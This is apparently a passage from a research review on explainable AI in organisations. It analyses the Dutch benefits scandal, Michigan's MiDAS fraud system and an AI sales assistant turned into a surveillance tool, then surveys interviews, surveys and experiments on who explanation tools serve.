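| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% | 4,948 |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% | 1,031 |
| Information had arrived after the decision and sat on file | 7.5% | 515 |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% | 344 |
| A hearing office had sent the case back | 0.5% | 34 |

Where the agency had averaged wages, it reversed the finding unless an employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. A reversal therefore does not prove that the claimant was honest, and some people who had hidden earnings probably benefited.

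Human involvement may explain part of the fall from 93% to 47.5%, but nobody assigned cases to staff at random, and staff may have handled a different mix. Even the lower figure is discouraging, because it means that with people involved, the agency still had to withdraw nearly half the accusations it re-examined.

#### What staff could do about an error

According to testimony in the district court's 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, published on FindLaw, the head of overpayment collection had no say in deciding whether a claimant had committed fraud and no power to stop collecting. When people called her unit to question a finding, staff told them to hang up and call customer service. The bankruptcy unit, which prepared files for lawyers opposing the cancellation of claimants' debts, had no procedure for checking whether the fraud finding was valid.

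The agency's director had the power to change the system. She testified that she knew of no issues beyond a "hiccup here or there". A senior official, Stephen Geskey, testified that he had recommended against the fraud decision trees and that his advice "went unheeded", though the record is unclear about which director he advised. In August 2015, after staff warned the director that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, she had the automatic findings switched off. Three months later, the US Department of Labor formally concluded that the automatic findings had broken federal regulations.

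Bridge Michigan reports that the state paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action. In the separate federal case, the appeals court ruled in 2023 that the two supervisors still being sued were immune, but it did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices had been lawful.

### The sales assistant in a Chinese firm

*From worker empowerment to managerial control* (Monod, Mayer and colleagues, 2023), an in-depth study of one firm, documents the sales case, which has no court record. The firm gave its salespeople an AI assistant to automate repetitive tasks and give them more information about their customers. The assistant helped them at first, but managers gradually realised what else it could do. Temple University's Translational Research Center (2025), summarising the work of its colleague Detmar Straub and his co-authors, reports that managers used the tool to monitor and evaluate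 salespeople, enforce compliance and eventually replace workers. The study is qualitative and traces the order of events, but it does not count lost jobs.

Data that helped salespeople prepare for customers could also help managers judge the salespeople, and managers had the authority to decide how to use it. The software had made no mistake that anyone could correct. As Benbya and colleagues would point out, whether the harm counts as unintended depends on whose intentions matter. Monod and colleagues say that the original design "seemingly" aimed to empower salespeople and that the change emerged organically, but a manager who checks a worker's figures every morning does so deliberately.

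Monod and colleagues conclude that firms should include workers in designing and introducing such tools, but a related study suggests this may not be enough. Monod, Watson-Manheim and colleagues (2023), in *(Un)intended Consequences of AI Sales Assistants*, examined an AI sales assistant at several companies. Its designers had taken account of values that mattered to sales staff, yet it became a system used only to track them. The researchers suggest that including all stakeholders might have produced a better result. Perhaps it would have, but a rule about who may see individual salespeople's data might bind the managers who run the tool two years later, which a design meeting cannot do.

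The setting may also have made the change easier. Chatham House (2024) describes AI tools in Chinese workplaces as giving employers more personal data than the job requires, and links this partly to a comparatively utilitarian view of privacy. The tool might have developed differently in a firm whose workers could veto monitoring.

### What each part of the system contributed

Bostrom and Heinen's four components give a way to sort these events.

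| | Dutch benefits office | MiDAS | Sales assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | A risk score based partly on nationality, without reasons | Averaged wages, and rules that treated silence as fraud | Data that could track salespeople as well as customers |
| People | Officials who suspected whole groups of parents | Claimants who no longer opened their accounts | Managers who discovered new uses for the tool |
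| Task | Checking an application that already carried a high score | Judging intent from a questionnaire | Selling while under observation |
| Structure | All-or-nothing repayment, upheld by the courts | Collectors who could not stop collection | Managers' control over both the tool and the jobs |

A table like this gives every cell the same weight. It is more informative to ask how much of the harm would remain if one component were removed.

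Without its risk model, the Dutch office would still have reclaimed whole years of benefit from parents with missing receipts, as it did before 2013. It might have chosen different parents, and fewer of foreign nationality, which matters a great deal to those families. But the debts would have been just as large, because the repayment rule determined their size.

In Michigan the technology contributed more, because the averaging produced most of the false alarms in the cases staff had handled. The organisation determined how much harm a false alarm caused. In the fully automated cases, a flagged file triggered a questionnaire, a rule counted no reply as fraud, and the case then went to a collection unit that could not question the result. The file could have gone to a caseworker who phoned the claimant and asked for weekly payslips.

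For the salespeople, the decisive change was structural, in that managers used their existing authority differently. *The lifecycle of algorithmic decision-making systems* (Marabelli, Newell and Handunge, 2021) divides the choices an organisation makes about such systems into design, implementation and use. The sales assistant became harmful during use, so a review before launch could have approved it in good faith.

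### Whether better explanations would have changed the outcome

The Dutch official might have benefited most from an explanation tool, having to examine an application with no idea what lay behind its score. If a feature attribution on the screen had shown that the applicant's foreign nationality raised the score, a conscientious official could have discounted the score or complained. But an official who already suspected foreign applicants might have taken the attribution as confirmation, as Preece and colleagues feared users would do with sensible-looking heat maps.

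The problem was also easier to find from the model's list of inputs. Anyone who had the list could have seen that it included nationality, without calculating how much nationality contributed to any score. The people who most needed the list were outside the office, in the courts, the data protection authority and parliament.

Knowing why the model had chosen their file would not have helped Dutch parents work out which receipt was missing. A plain letter naming the receipt would have helped parents who still had it. But even an accurate, clear letter would not have helped a parent who really had paid €300 too little, because they would still have lost the full €12,000 under the rule.

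MiDAS is evidence against the common belief that fixed rules solve the problem of explanation. Marabelli and colleagues contrast transparent, static algorithms with "blackboxed" learned ones, and warn against using obscure algorithms in decisions about people, such as hiring. Michigan's system was static. The agency could read its own logic trees, so a post-hoc tool such as SHAP would have given it no information it couldn't already look up. Claimants saw very little of that logic. The district judge held that the questionnaires did not describe the alleged wrongdoing specifically enough. He thought the later notices described it adequately but came too late. A 2016 state audit found that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

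A better letter could have helped claimants correct these errors. The invented worker could have answered with a termination letter or a payslip if the agency had written, "We divided your $6,500 over 13 weeks. You reported no income in the last eight. Were you working then?" The agency's reasons for reversal allow a rough estimate of how many people this might have helped. In 22.5% of the reversed cases, the deciding information was either new from the claimant or already on file but late. In another 72%, the problem was averaging, and an unknown share of those claimants could have disproved the average if they had known about it. A clear, early explanation might therefore have prevented between about a fifth and nearly all of these errors.

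That range holds only if the letter arrived and somebody with authority read the reply, and neither was certain. Broe had stopped opening the account where the agency sent its messages, so better wording would not have reached him. Bauserman received his notices, understood them well enough to protest and met the deadline, but still lost his refund. Dropping the averaging rule, by contrast, would have removed 72% of the reversed findings without relying on mail delivery, the claimant or the caseworker.

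Explanations would have helped least in the sales case, and could have made matters worse. A tool that explained which habits had lowered a salesperson's performance rating would have been useful to the salesperson, but it would also have given the manager a more detailed record of the salesperson's behaviour. The workers' problem was that they had no control over who used the data, and explaining the tool's output more clearly would not have changed that.

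| Person | Had adequate reasons? | Could act on them? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch official reviewing a high score | No | Yes, within the repayment rule |
| Dutch parent with a misplaced receipt | Often not | Yes, if told which receipt |
| Dutch parent who had underpaid slightly | Often not | Hardly, until the courts changed course in 2019 |
| Michigan claimant answering the questionnaire | No | Partly |
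| Bauserman, after the notices | Probably | He could protest, but not halt collection |
| Head of collection in Michigan | No | No |
| Chinese salesperson | Not the main problem | No |

Better explanations alone would have helped most in the cases where reasons were missing and the person had some power to act. In the other cases, someone would also have had to change a rule or give a person more authority. The legal right to an explanation, covered in a later section, has the same limit if it comes without a right to suspend the decision.

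### How far these reports can be trusted

All three systems are known because they went wrong. Journalists, claimants' lawyers and a parliamentary committee had reasons to investigate the two public ones, whereas a benefits system that works tolerably doesn't attract lawsuits. Other agencies may send equally vague letters and have equally powerless collection staff, but accuse few innocent people because their data are better. Without such agencies for comparison, these cases can show that an arrangement can cause harm, but not how often it does.

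The error rates for MiDAS are more reliable than those case reports usually offer, because the agency set out to review every fraud finding from a fixed period, not only those that people complained about. However, a review of accusations cannot reveal fraud that the system missed. The numbers also vary between accounts. Bridge Michigan writes of 40,000 people who had made valid claims, but by May 2017 the agency had upheld 7,582 fraud findings in the cases with staff involvement alone.

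Court records have their own biases. Geskey was a defendant when he testified that he had advised against the decision trees, so the claim served his interests. In Bauserman's case, the Michigan Supreme Court was deciding only whether the plaintiffs could sue for damages, so it had to treat their factual allegations as true. When the federal appeals court granted the supervisors immunity, it was deciding whether earlier cases had clearly warned them that their conduct was unlawful, so its ruling does not show whether an ordinary claimant could understand the questionnaire.

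Hindsight affects all of these accounts, including which causes they identify. Palmen's memo looks decisive now because she was right. Large organisations produce many internal warnings, and an inquiry rarely counts the ones that turned out to be mistaken.

### The simpler reading

One could explain the two public scandals without sociotechnical theory. Michigan averaged people's wages, a faulty calculation that the federal government later disallowed. The Netherlands had a harsh repayment rule and a model that discriminated by nationality. On this reading, the remedy is to fix the calculation, obey the law and change the repayment rule.

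For MiDAS, the agency's review makes a rough test possible. If averaging were the whole explanation, the findings should hold up once the averaging cases are set aside. Removing the 4,948 reversals due to averaging leaves 9,506 reviewed cases, and the agency reversed 1,924 of those, or about one in five. The reasons included information that nobody had obtained, information that sat on file and overpayments that had never happened. So the faulty rule explains most of the reversals, and a substantial remainder comes from how the agency gathered and handled evidence. (The split is approximate, because the agency listed one main reason for each reversal and some cases may have had several.)

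The simple reading also doesn't explain why the automatic findings continued for 22 months when the averaging rule was wrong from the first day. Explaining the delay requires looking beyond the model and the law to who received complaints, who could change the software and what the director heard, though it doesn't require a theory from 1977.

The Dutch case fits the simple reading better. The repayment rule harmed parents before the risk model existed, and the debts were large whether families were selected by an official, an investigator or a risk score. A sociotechnical analyst can count the rule as part of the organisation's structure, but this is true by definition and adds little to the statement that the rule was too harsh. Sociotechnical theory helps more in explaining why courts, ministers and senior officials left the rule in place for so long.

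A faulty model or an unlawful policy does not explain the sales assistant case well, since the assistant's tracking could hurt salespeople only if it worked. The strongest rival explanation in this case is managers' power, because managers who can watch their staff will do so with whatever tool they have. To test this, a researcher would need to compare firms that installed the same assistant, some of which let managers see individual salespeople's data and some of which did not.

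## Interviews and surveys on who explanation tools serve

Lawsuits and inquiries uncover systems that failed badly, but researchers have relied mostly on interviews and surveys to learn who explanation tools serve in ordinary organisations. For years, they mainly questioned the people who build AI.

### Who used explanations in 2019

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020; first posted in 2019) draws on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Fiddler Labs, which sells such tools, led those interviews and asked about the teams' difficulties and whether explanations would help. The other 30 or so people described how their organisations already used explanations. Roughly half of them were research scientists or engineers and a third were executives. Most of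 their organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice for the industry.

Most of the deployments participants described served machine learning engineers, who used explanations to debug models and check them before release. Feature attribution was the most common technique, usually as Shapley values, and nobody reported deploying a global method. The paper lists eight selected uses, five for engineers and the other three for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None was for a loan applicant, a policyholder or someone whose post a moderator had taken down.

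Bhatt and colleagues use "end user" both for people who make decisions with a model's help and for people the model affects. Loan officers and others in the first group got some explanations, but the people affected got almost none.

One firm in the study explained credit models for lenders. Before a launch, risk analysts reviewed the Shapley values to see whether the model relied on the same inputs a person would. The firm generated explanations only after loan officers had checked the model's outputs and decided whether to override them. If daily work followed the same order, the explanations came too late to inform the officers' decisions. Customer-support staff could use them to tell an applicant, for example, that 55% of the decision had depended on age, but the firm did not yet show them to applicants directly.

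Engineers had more use for explanation tools. A company that detected drivers' facial expressions found that its model for raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. An engineer who learns this can change the model or the training data.

The interviewees gave several reasons for not showing explanations more widely. Organisations still treated the judgement of subject experts as the standard of truth, so an explanation that disagreed with the experts was useful for finding faults but awkward to show a customer. Some methods were also too slow, including one that an insurer wanted to use to tell drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums. When the insurer did run it, it often picked out unusual drivers who influenced everybody's premium. Three organisations raised privacy concerns, because an explanation can leak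 information about a model or its training data. Many organisations had no clear idea what they wanted an explanation for.

A commentary on the study, Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, adds that engineers may not have enough incentive to share what they learn about a model's faults. Faster and more accurate methods would remove the technical obstacles but wouldn't change the incentives. The interviews can't separate the effects of technical obstacles from those of weak incentives, because a company that would rather not show customers its model's weaknesses can truthfully say that the computation is slow.

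Decker, Gross and colleagues interviewed 36 people from Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes for *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023). Explanation methods still centred on data scientists and model testing, and interviewees still complained about computing time. Some data scientists doubted that the methods could cope with complex models, and relied on performance tests instead. Others disliked being responsible for systems that are hard to test, and valued the methods because they felt an explanation took some of that burden off them.

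### How needs change during a project

In *Who needs to know what, when?*, Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues (2021) examined how users' needs change over the life of a project, which a list of users can obscure. In August and September 2019 they interviewed 30 employees of a large technology and consulting company, which they call TechCorp. All had worked on AI for analysing text and had explained such a system to somebody else.

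| Stage | Who wants an explanation | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Researchers and developers | Why it makes its predictions, and where it goes wrong |
| Showing a client that it could work | The client's managers, subject experts and lawyers | What data it learned from, what it cannot yet do, whether it meets privacy rules |
| Daily use | The client's staff | Why an output is not what they expected, and what they can do about it |

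One of TechCorp's systems listed leading medical experts on a given disease. Clients wanted an explanation when a name they expected was missing, which could happen when the software wrongly merged two people's records. A general account of the model would not have helped them much. A data scientist at the company said clients often asked whether their business could change a given factor. Her example was the number of dependants on a loan application, which a lender cannot change.

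The form of explanation also had to change. One researcher first showed subject experts a diagram of the model and some equations, then switched to examples after a few weeks. A product manager tried a chart from LIME, a popular attribution method that uses a simpler model to approximate the original model near one case. Business users found the chart's percentages confusing, partly because they did not match the confidence score, and asked for a written summary.

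The people who use an explanation tool can also change over time. At one financial client, a specialist in the data science team first looked after the model, but in later projects IT staff with little experience of AI took over. An explanation screen that suited the specialist could suit the IT staff poorly.

Dhanorkar and colleagues had no access to clients or end users, so everything they report about those people's needs comes from TechCorp employees. Some of these employees also had a commercial reason to explain less, because they worried about revealing proprietary technology. One strategist said that "we never sit down and explain". Such a company may be right that its clients prefer a short summary, but researchers should ask the clients as well.

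### What users, builders and policymakers report

Between October 2025 and April 2026, Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 end users of generative AI (chatbots and similar tools), 94 builders and 56 policymakers. The builders were developers and product staff, and the policymakers worked on AI regulation or advised on it.

Participants rated 13 kinds of disclosure. Six were things a person might see while using a tool, such as source citations, plain-language explanations and confidence indicators. The other seven concerned the way a company runs and oversees the tool, such as privacy policies, independent audits and public documentation. Participants rated the importance of each from 1 to 5, and said whether a tool they had used recently or used regularly offered it. The researchers put both answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted:

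$$\text{gap} = 100 \cdot \frac{\bar{r} - 1}{4} \;-\; 100 \cdot \frac{Y}{Y + N}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is a group's mean importance rating, and $Y$ and $N$ are the numbers of people who answered yes and no about availability. If a feature's mean rating is 4.2, which rescales to 80, and 45 people say their tool has it while 55 say it doesn't, the gap is 80 − 45 = 35 points. The second term excludes anyone who answers "don't know".

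| | End users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean importance (0–100) | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Mean perceived availability | 46.9% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| Mean gap in points | 35.6 | 19.4 | 23.0 |
| Current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

The table takes its mean gaps from a figure note in the paper because the note also reports importance and availability. The main text gives slightly different mean gaps of 35, 17 and 22 points.

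The first row shows that end users rated the features as slightly less important on average than builders did, yet they reported 18 points less availability. All three groups also named accuracy and privacy as the two things that mattered most to them when using AI. The difference between the groups therefore comes from what people think they are getting, and hardly at all from how much they want.

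This complicates the criticism by Miller and colleagues that researchers build explanations for themselves, which suggests that users and builders want different things. If the two groups mostly want the same things, a company could do a lot for end users by making existing information easier to find and read.

However, the ratings probably exaggerate the agreement, because participants could rate every feature as important. Group averages for every feature fell between 3.97 and 4.75 out of 5. The groups differed more when they had to choose. Smith and colleagues showed everyone the same chatbot answer about the location of the magnetic north pole and asked which additions would be most useful. Sources were in the top three for 72% of end users but only 48% of builders. Builders were also more likely than end users to say that understanding how AI works was among their main concerns, as Miller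 and colleagues would expect.

All three groups wanted to know how certain a system is of its answer but felt they seldom could. The gap for this feature was 55 points among end users, 29 among builders and 30 among policymakers.

### Perceived and actual availability

In the survey, 73% of builders but only 29% of end users knew of system cards, even though a card on a public website is equally available to both groups. Perceived availability therefore depends on whether a company has published something, and on whether the person has come across it and recognised it as what the question meant. Participants also had different tools in mind, so some of the difference could reflect the products they use.

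Smith and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign of power, because the groups with most influence over AI report the smallest gaps. The results fit that interpretation, but builders could also report smaller gaps because they know where to look for information. For example, 80% of builders thought privacy information was available, compared with 66% of end users, although it is usually in the same settings menu for both. To test the two explanations, a researcher could give both groups the same product, list what it discloses, and see how much each group finds.

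Among people who knew of system cards, end users rated the cards' usefulness at 69 out of 100 and builders rated it at 80. End users who have heard of system cards are probably more technical than most, so 69 may overstate how useful end users in general would find them.

The "don't know" answers also affect the results. Of the 400 participants, 121 could not say whether independent audits were available, and 97 could not say whether public documentation was. For features that appear during use, the number was between 10 and 35. If 20 people out of 100 say yes, 30 say no and 50 don't know, the survey's method leaves out the unsure people and gives an availability of 40%. Counting them as not having the feature lowers availability to 20% and widens the gap by 20 points. The published gaps for audits and documentation may therefore be too small as a measure of how well information reaches people,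 and they could be wrong in either direction as a measure of what companies publish.

The sample leans towards people who are at ease with AI. About 65% were under 35 and 59% used generative AI every day. Most came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 110 came through the researchers' professional contacts. The survey also has no group for affected people.

### Roles, or goals and knowledge

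The survey sorts people by role, as most research on explanation does. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez et al., 2021) argues for a finer description. The first part of its framework covers what a person knows and the contexts in which that knowledge appears. The second part covers what the person wants, divided into long-term goals, shorter-term objectives and specific tasks.

If a bank refused a data scientist's mortgage application, a list of roles would class her as an affected person. Dhar and colleagues expect affected people to have little technical knowledge. She could read Shapley values, but they would not help her contest the refusal. A designer who knew only her role would guess her goal correctly but underestimate her knowledge, so designers need to ask about both.

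The two approaches predict different things. If needs depend on role, a person should want much the same information whatever they are doing. If needs depend on goals and tasks, the same person's choices should change with the task. Smith and colleagues gave every participant a second scenario to compare with the north pole question:

- End users asked a chatbot about a headache that had lasted four hours. The share who put usage limits among the three most useful features rose from 12% to 44%.
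- Builders had to choose a model for a product. The share who picked at least one feature concerning company oversight, such as an audit, rose from 56% to 77%.
- Policymakers were preparing a briefing on AI rules, but their task was still to judge a chatbot's answer. They did not move towards oversight features.

This favours the account based on goals and tasks. The policymakers are the strongest evidence, since their profession alone did not make them ask for what a regulator needs. The wording of the usage limits may explain part of the end users' change, though. The limit in the north pole scenario warned against relying on the system for "final academic claims", which few people would find helpful, while the one in the headache scenario advised seeing a medical professional.

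Roles can still help an organisation find the people it has neglected, because the gap in availability between builders and end users is large and the organisation can see someone's role without interviewing them. A sensible design process might then ask those people about their tasks.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, also found that people in different roles shared some needs. They interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, all but two of whom had experience of more than one role. Legal and contracting specialists wanted similar explanations, and both end users and policy analysts could need to know about the unusual cases in which a system is likely to fail.

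### People who do not want more explanations

Only about half of these 18 professionals said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had received. Some did not care how a system worked as long as it did the job. This surprised Hoffman and colleagues, who had expected everyone to ask for more.

Many in the other half still wanted to know what data a system had learned from and whether those data matched their own situation. They wanted to try the system on difficult cases or talk to the engineers who had built it. One had learned more from a stranger's YouTube videos than from anyone at work. The interviewers had asked mainly about how AI systems work, and someone who wants to know when a system fails could truthfully say they don't need that explained. Five participants also complained that the explanations they got were always at the wrong level of detail, so some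 of the indifference may be a reaction to bad explanations.

The 18 participants spoke more often about other people's need for explanations than about their own. People seem more willing to recommend explanations for others than to ask for them, which is a reason to be a little wary of the studies by Bhatt, Dhanorkar and their colleagues, in which engineers and consultants describe what customers need. But the participants all had postgraduate degrees, and several could phone a developer when something went wrong. A benefits caseworker usually can't, and may need the tool to explain more.

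Clinicians also expected to need explanations less as they became familiar with a tool and saw that its warnings were reliable. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units and showed them a prototype that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists the three main factors behind each warning. The clinicians thought explanations would help most with complex patients, for junior staff and when a tool is new.

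That expectation matches the prediction from sociotechnical theory that a tool's effects change as people get used to it. But it is only a forecast, because none of the 14 had used an AI-driven warning system at work and the researchers did not follow them over time. Losing interest in explanations could be good or bad. A nurse who has seen 200 accurate warnings may be right to act on the next one without reading the reasons, but that habit is dangerous if the hospital changes its equipment and the model starts to make mistakes.

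Rahman and colleagues also showed the clinicians explanations of the same warning from two methods. For one patient, one method put the vital sign that had set off the alarm at the top of its list, and the other omitted it. The disagreement did not greatly trouble the clinicians, who said they would examine the patient anyway. Several trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

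The researchers used only correct predictions in these scenarios so that they could study disagreement between explanations. As a result, ignoring a strange explanation could do no harm. On a ward, nobody knows in advance which warnings are false, and an explanation that makes no clinical sense might be one of the few clues. We therefore can't tell from the interviews whether clinicians would be as relaxed about a poor explanation if some of the warnings were wrong.

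### Feeling informed and finding the fault

Most of these studies find that explanation tools serve builders best, but the other groups get very little. In the 2026 survey, 47% of builders did not say that current practice reflected their needs very well. *Explainability for Embedding AI* (Weber, 2025) reports three online surveys that looked more closely at developers.

The first study covered developers and the general public, and half the participants were students. Of the participants, 116 answered questions about nine AI applications and five ordinary programs, such as a web browser and office software. People with little affinity for technology wanted explanations of the ordinary programs as much as of the AI, so their wish for explanations may have little to do with AI in particular. Those with more affinity wanted fewer explanations of ordinary software, but they wanted explanations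 of AI about as much as everyone else did.

In the second survey, 17 computer science students and professionals judged examples of LIME and SHAP. About half found the tools helpful, and about half saw no immediate benefit. Two-thirds thought the tools did not help them decide how much to trust a system. People with several years of data science experience were more positive, though only half of them saw some benefit for finding faults, and the rest were neutral.

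The third survey had people use the tools as well as give their opinions. Weber gave 21 people, 14 of them computer science students, a model that predicts Californian house prices and asked them to use LIME and SHAP to check whether it worked as intended. Each person saw a sound version of the data and a faulty one, in which Weber had replaced the income figures for a quarter of the more expensive homes and swapped the labels for longitude and number of households. As a result, latitude appeared to matter a great deal and longitude hardly at all, which makes little sense for a location.

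Participants said they understood the model well, found the explanations plausible and had confidence in the model. Two of them found a planted fault using SHAP, and one did using LIME.

Both tools would have looked successful if the survey had stopped after the questions about understanding. The same doubt applies to the other studies in which people say they want or value explanations. In the 2026 survey, for instance, one option for the north pole question was the chatbot's claim that it had compared several sources and chosen the one with the strongest scientific consensus. Participants could find that reassuring but had no way of knowing whether the chatbot had done so. If people want an explanation, that is a good reason to test it, but only a test can show whether it improves decisions.

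Weber's result gives more reason to be cautious about self-report than to judge the tools. The sample was small and mostly inexperienced, and neither tool was designed specifically for debugging. No group searched for the faults without a tool, so we can't tell whether LIME and SHAP helped a little, made no difference or drew attention away from the data.

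## Experiments on developers who write explanations for others

Sociotechnical theory predicts that developers who explain a model to others will include what developers want to know and leave out much of what users need. Interviews can't test this well, because they record what developers say about their explanations. For *Beyond SHAP and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Gilles and colleagues (2025) had 194 graduate students write explanations for nurses and patients, then examined those explanations.

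### The screening app and the six policies

The students had to explain a hypothetical smartphone app that screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from uncontrolled diabetes. A nurse or trained volunteer clips a lens to the phone and photographs the patient's eye, at a mobile clinic or in the patient's home. A neural network then grades the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Similar devices are already on the market. Each student received a trained network and a public set of eye photographs, and had to explain the system as a whole and a single result.

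The students did the task as part of their homework for a course on building software with machine learning. Of these students, 63% had done data science in a job, an internship or research, and 51% had done software engineering. The researchers regard them as typical of people early in a technical career.

Laws and company policies increasingly tell developers to explain their systems, so the first experiment also tested whether a policy's wording matters. The researchers randomly gave each of 124 students one of six versions of a policy. Three were short and general. The other three were comprehensive and listed specific duties, such as telling people that the system was automated, which personal data it used, what its limits were and how to report harm. Within each set of three, each version gave a different purpose for explaining.

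| Stated purpose | Short policy | Comprehensive policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 students | 20 students |
| Effective collaboration between people and AI | 24 students | 17 students |
| Preserving people's dignity | 26 students | 20 students |

These students chose their own audience and assessed their own compliance, but compliance did not affect their grades. In another semester, 70 students did the second experiment. All got the comprehensive policy without its opening sentence and had to write for nurses and patients. Their grades depended on compliance.

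### Wording made little difference

The students explained the app with the tools they knew. In the first experiment, 98% of the explanations of a single result included the eye photograph with some areas highlighted or boxed. Most students marked these areas using anchors, a method that looks for parts of an input that are enough on their own to produce the model's output. For the general explanation, over half reported technical test results and described how the training data were distributed.

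The policy's length and stated purpose had little effect on any of this. Students tended to report the model's accuracy even when their policy didn't require it. They rarely named the organisation responsible for the app, although the first sentence of the policy required it. Abba Omar and colleagues conclude that students mostly wrote what they already understood and found intuitive.

However, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If half the students met a requirement, the margin of error on the difference in compliance between the 67 students on short policies and the 57 on comprehensive ones would be about plus or minus 18 percentage points. A ten-point increase from the longer policy could easily have gone unnoticed.

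### Grading raised compliance

When grades depended on the policy, compliance rose for almost every requirement. Even so, only 20% of the students in the second experiment stated which personal data the app had used, and 47% gave a way to report misuse or harm. Some students encouraged readers to report problems but gave no contact details.

The experiments differed in audience as well as grading. Students in the second class could not choose their audience, and a student who has to write for a nurse may think of the app's limits without being graded on them. The researchers reduced this difference by analysing only those explanations from the first experiment that students had chosen to write for nurses or patients. But students who choose to write for patients may already be more thoughtful.

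The two classes might also have differed in ability or effort. As one check, Abba Omar and colleagues report that the second class did not name the responsible organisation significantly more or less often than the first, although the second policy no longer asked for it. This suggests that the second class did not simply volunteer more information. It can't rule out that they were better at following instructions, because they had not been told to name the organisation. To isolate the effect of grading, researchers would have to randomly assign grading and audience separately within one class.

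Students also judged their own work poorly. In the first experiment, many claimed to have met requirements that they clearly had not. They were more candid about writing in plain language, which almost everyone found difficult. One objected that "perfect English and documentation skills aren't typically required of software experts".

### Four ways the explanations failed

Compliance did not make an explanation useful, so the researchers also looked for common faults and found four. One explanation could have several.

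| Fault | Example | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Even an expert could not interpret it, or it was technically wrong | A list of raw pixel scores | 7% of explanations of a single result, 12% of general ones |
| The reader needed to know machine learning | "Kappa", "confusion matrix", or highlighted patches with no description | 88% of all explanations |
| The reader needed to know medicine | "Microaneurysms" in a text for patients | 22% of explanations for patients |
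| It ignored the setting in which people would use the app | Accuracy for each group of patients, with no advice to take extra care with some of them | 66% of all explanations |

Only the last fault became significantly less common in the second experiment, mainly in the explanations for nurses. When a policy requires writers to cover harms and how to report them, they have to think beyond the model, even if they are only trying to comply. The plain-language requirement had no such effect. Students could meet most requirements by adding a fact, but writing plainly meant rethinking the whole text.

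### A poor explanation and a good one

One student, labelled FP7, gave a chart of SHAP values for inputs with names such as "image_embedding_973". A neural network turns a photograph into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, before it makes a prediction. Item 973 on that list has no agreed meaning and does not correspond to a particular part of the eye, so even a developer could learn little from its SHAP value.

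Another student, FP01, listed the patient's name or ID, gender, age and diagnosis, then wrote a three-sentence summary. It opens, "Your eye scan shows proliferative diabetic retinopathy, a serious condition." The second sentence describes the disease and its dangers, and the last is an instruction to see an eye specialist urgently. The table compares the chart and the summary on questions a patient might ask.

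| Patient's question | FP7's chart | FP01's summary |
|---|---|---|
| What did the scan find? | Only a number | A named disease |
| How serious is it? | No answer | It can cause severe loss of vision or blindness |
| What should I do now? | No answer | See an eye specialist urgently |
| What in my photograph led to this result? | Numbered items with no meaning | No answer; it describes the disease in general |
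| How often is the app wrong? | No answer | No answer |

FP01's summary is much better for the patient because it leads to an appointment, but it contains almost nothing about the model. Anyone with the same diagnosis could receive the same three sentences, whichever parts of the photograph the network had relied on. The sentences would be just as convincing if the diagnosis were wrong. The summary is a well-written result letter, which may be what a patient needs most, but writing one doesn't require an explanation tool.

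The clinicians whom the researchers consulted wanted even less than the better students provided. They preferred not to show patients a highlighted photograph at all. By the norms of clinical communication, a patient should get the result, the next step and someone to contact with questions or doubts. (The policy would add the personal data used.)

The policy also asked for an eighth-grade reading level, roughly that of a 13-year-old, in anything written for untrained readers. The researchers tested this with the Flesch–Kincaid formula:

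$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \cdot \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \cdot \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Only four explanations of a single result passed, and no student passed with both explanations. But the formula is a crude test. FP01's summary has 41 words, 74 syllables and three sentences, so it scores about 11 and would fail on its own. Without the words "proliferative diabetic retinopathy" it would score about 8, but the patient would no longer have the name of the condition to repeat to the specialist. The low number of passes therefore makes the students' writing for patients look worse than it was. The finding that 88% of explanations needed technical expertise is more informative because it is based on the texts' content.

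### Judgements by researchers and by readers

The 88% figure is the researchers' own judgement, as they did not test the explanations on nurses or patients. They were well prepared to judge, having interviewed regulators, medical professionals and people with diabetes, and spent two years visiting diabetes conferences. Two raters who separately coded 40 explanations agreed almost perfectly, which shows that they applied the same standard, but a nurse might apply a different one. The researchers acknowledge that they may be more critical than ordinary users.

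Some faults hardly need a test, such as giving patients a row of pixel scores that none of them could use. Other cases are harder to judge, such as a highlighted photograph with a paragraph of slightly technical text. Nurses who photograph eyes every day might understand it, or might wrongly believe that they did. A researcher could find out by giving nurses the explanation and asking which patients they would refer for a second examination. Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, a team that overlaps with this one, found in an earlier study of how to write such policies that studies with human subjects were an important form of evidence.

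Abba Omar and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to a lack of imagination, meaning that students did not realise how much a patient's needs differed from their own. Miller and colleagues similarly complain that AI researchers build explanations for themselves. A more charitable reading is that the students had no clinician to ask, had just learned about explanation tools in class, and reasonably used them in their homework. Developers at a medical company would probably have more contact with clinicians.

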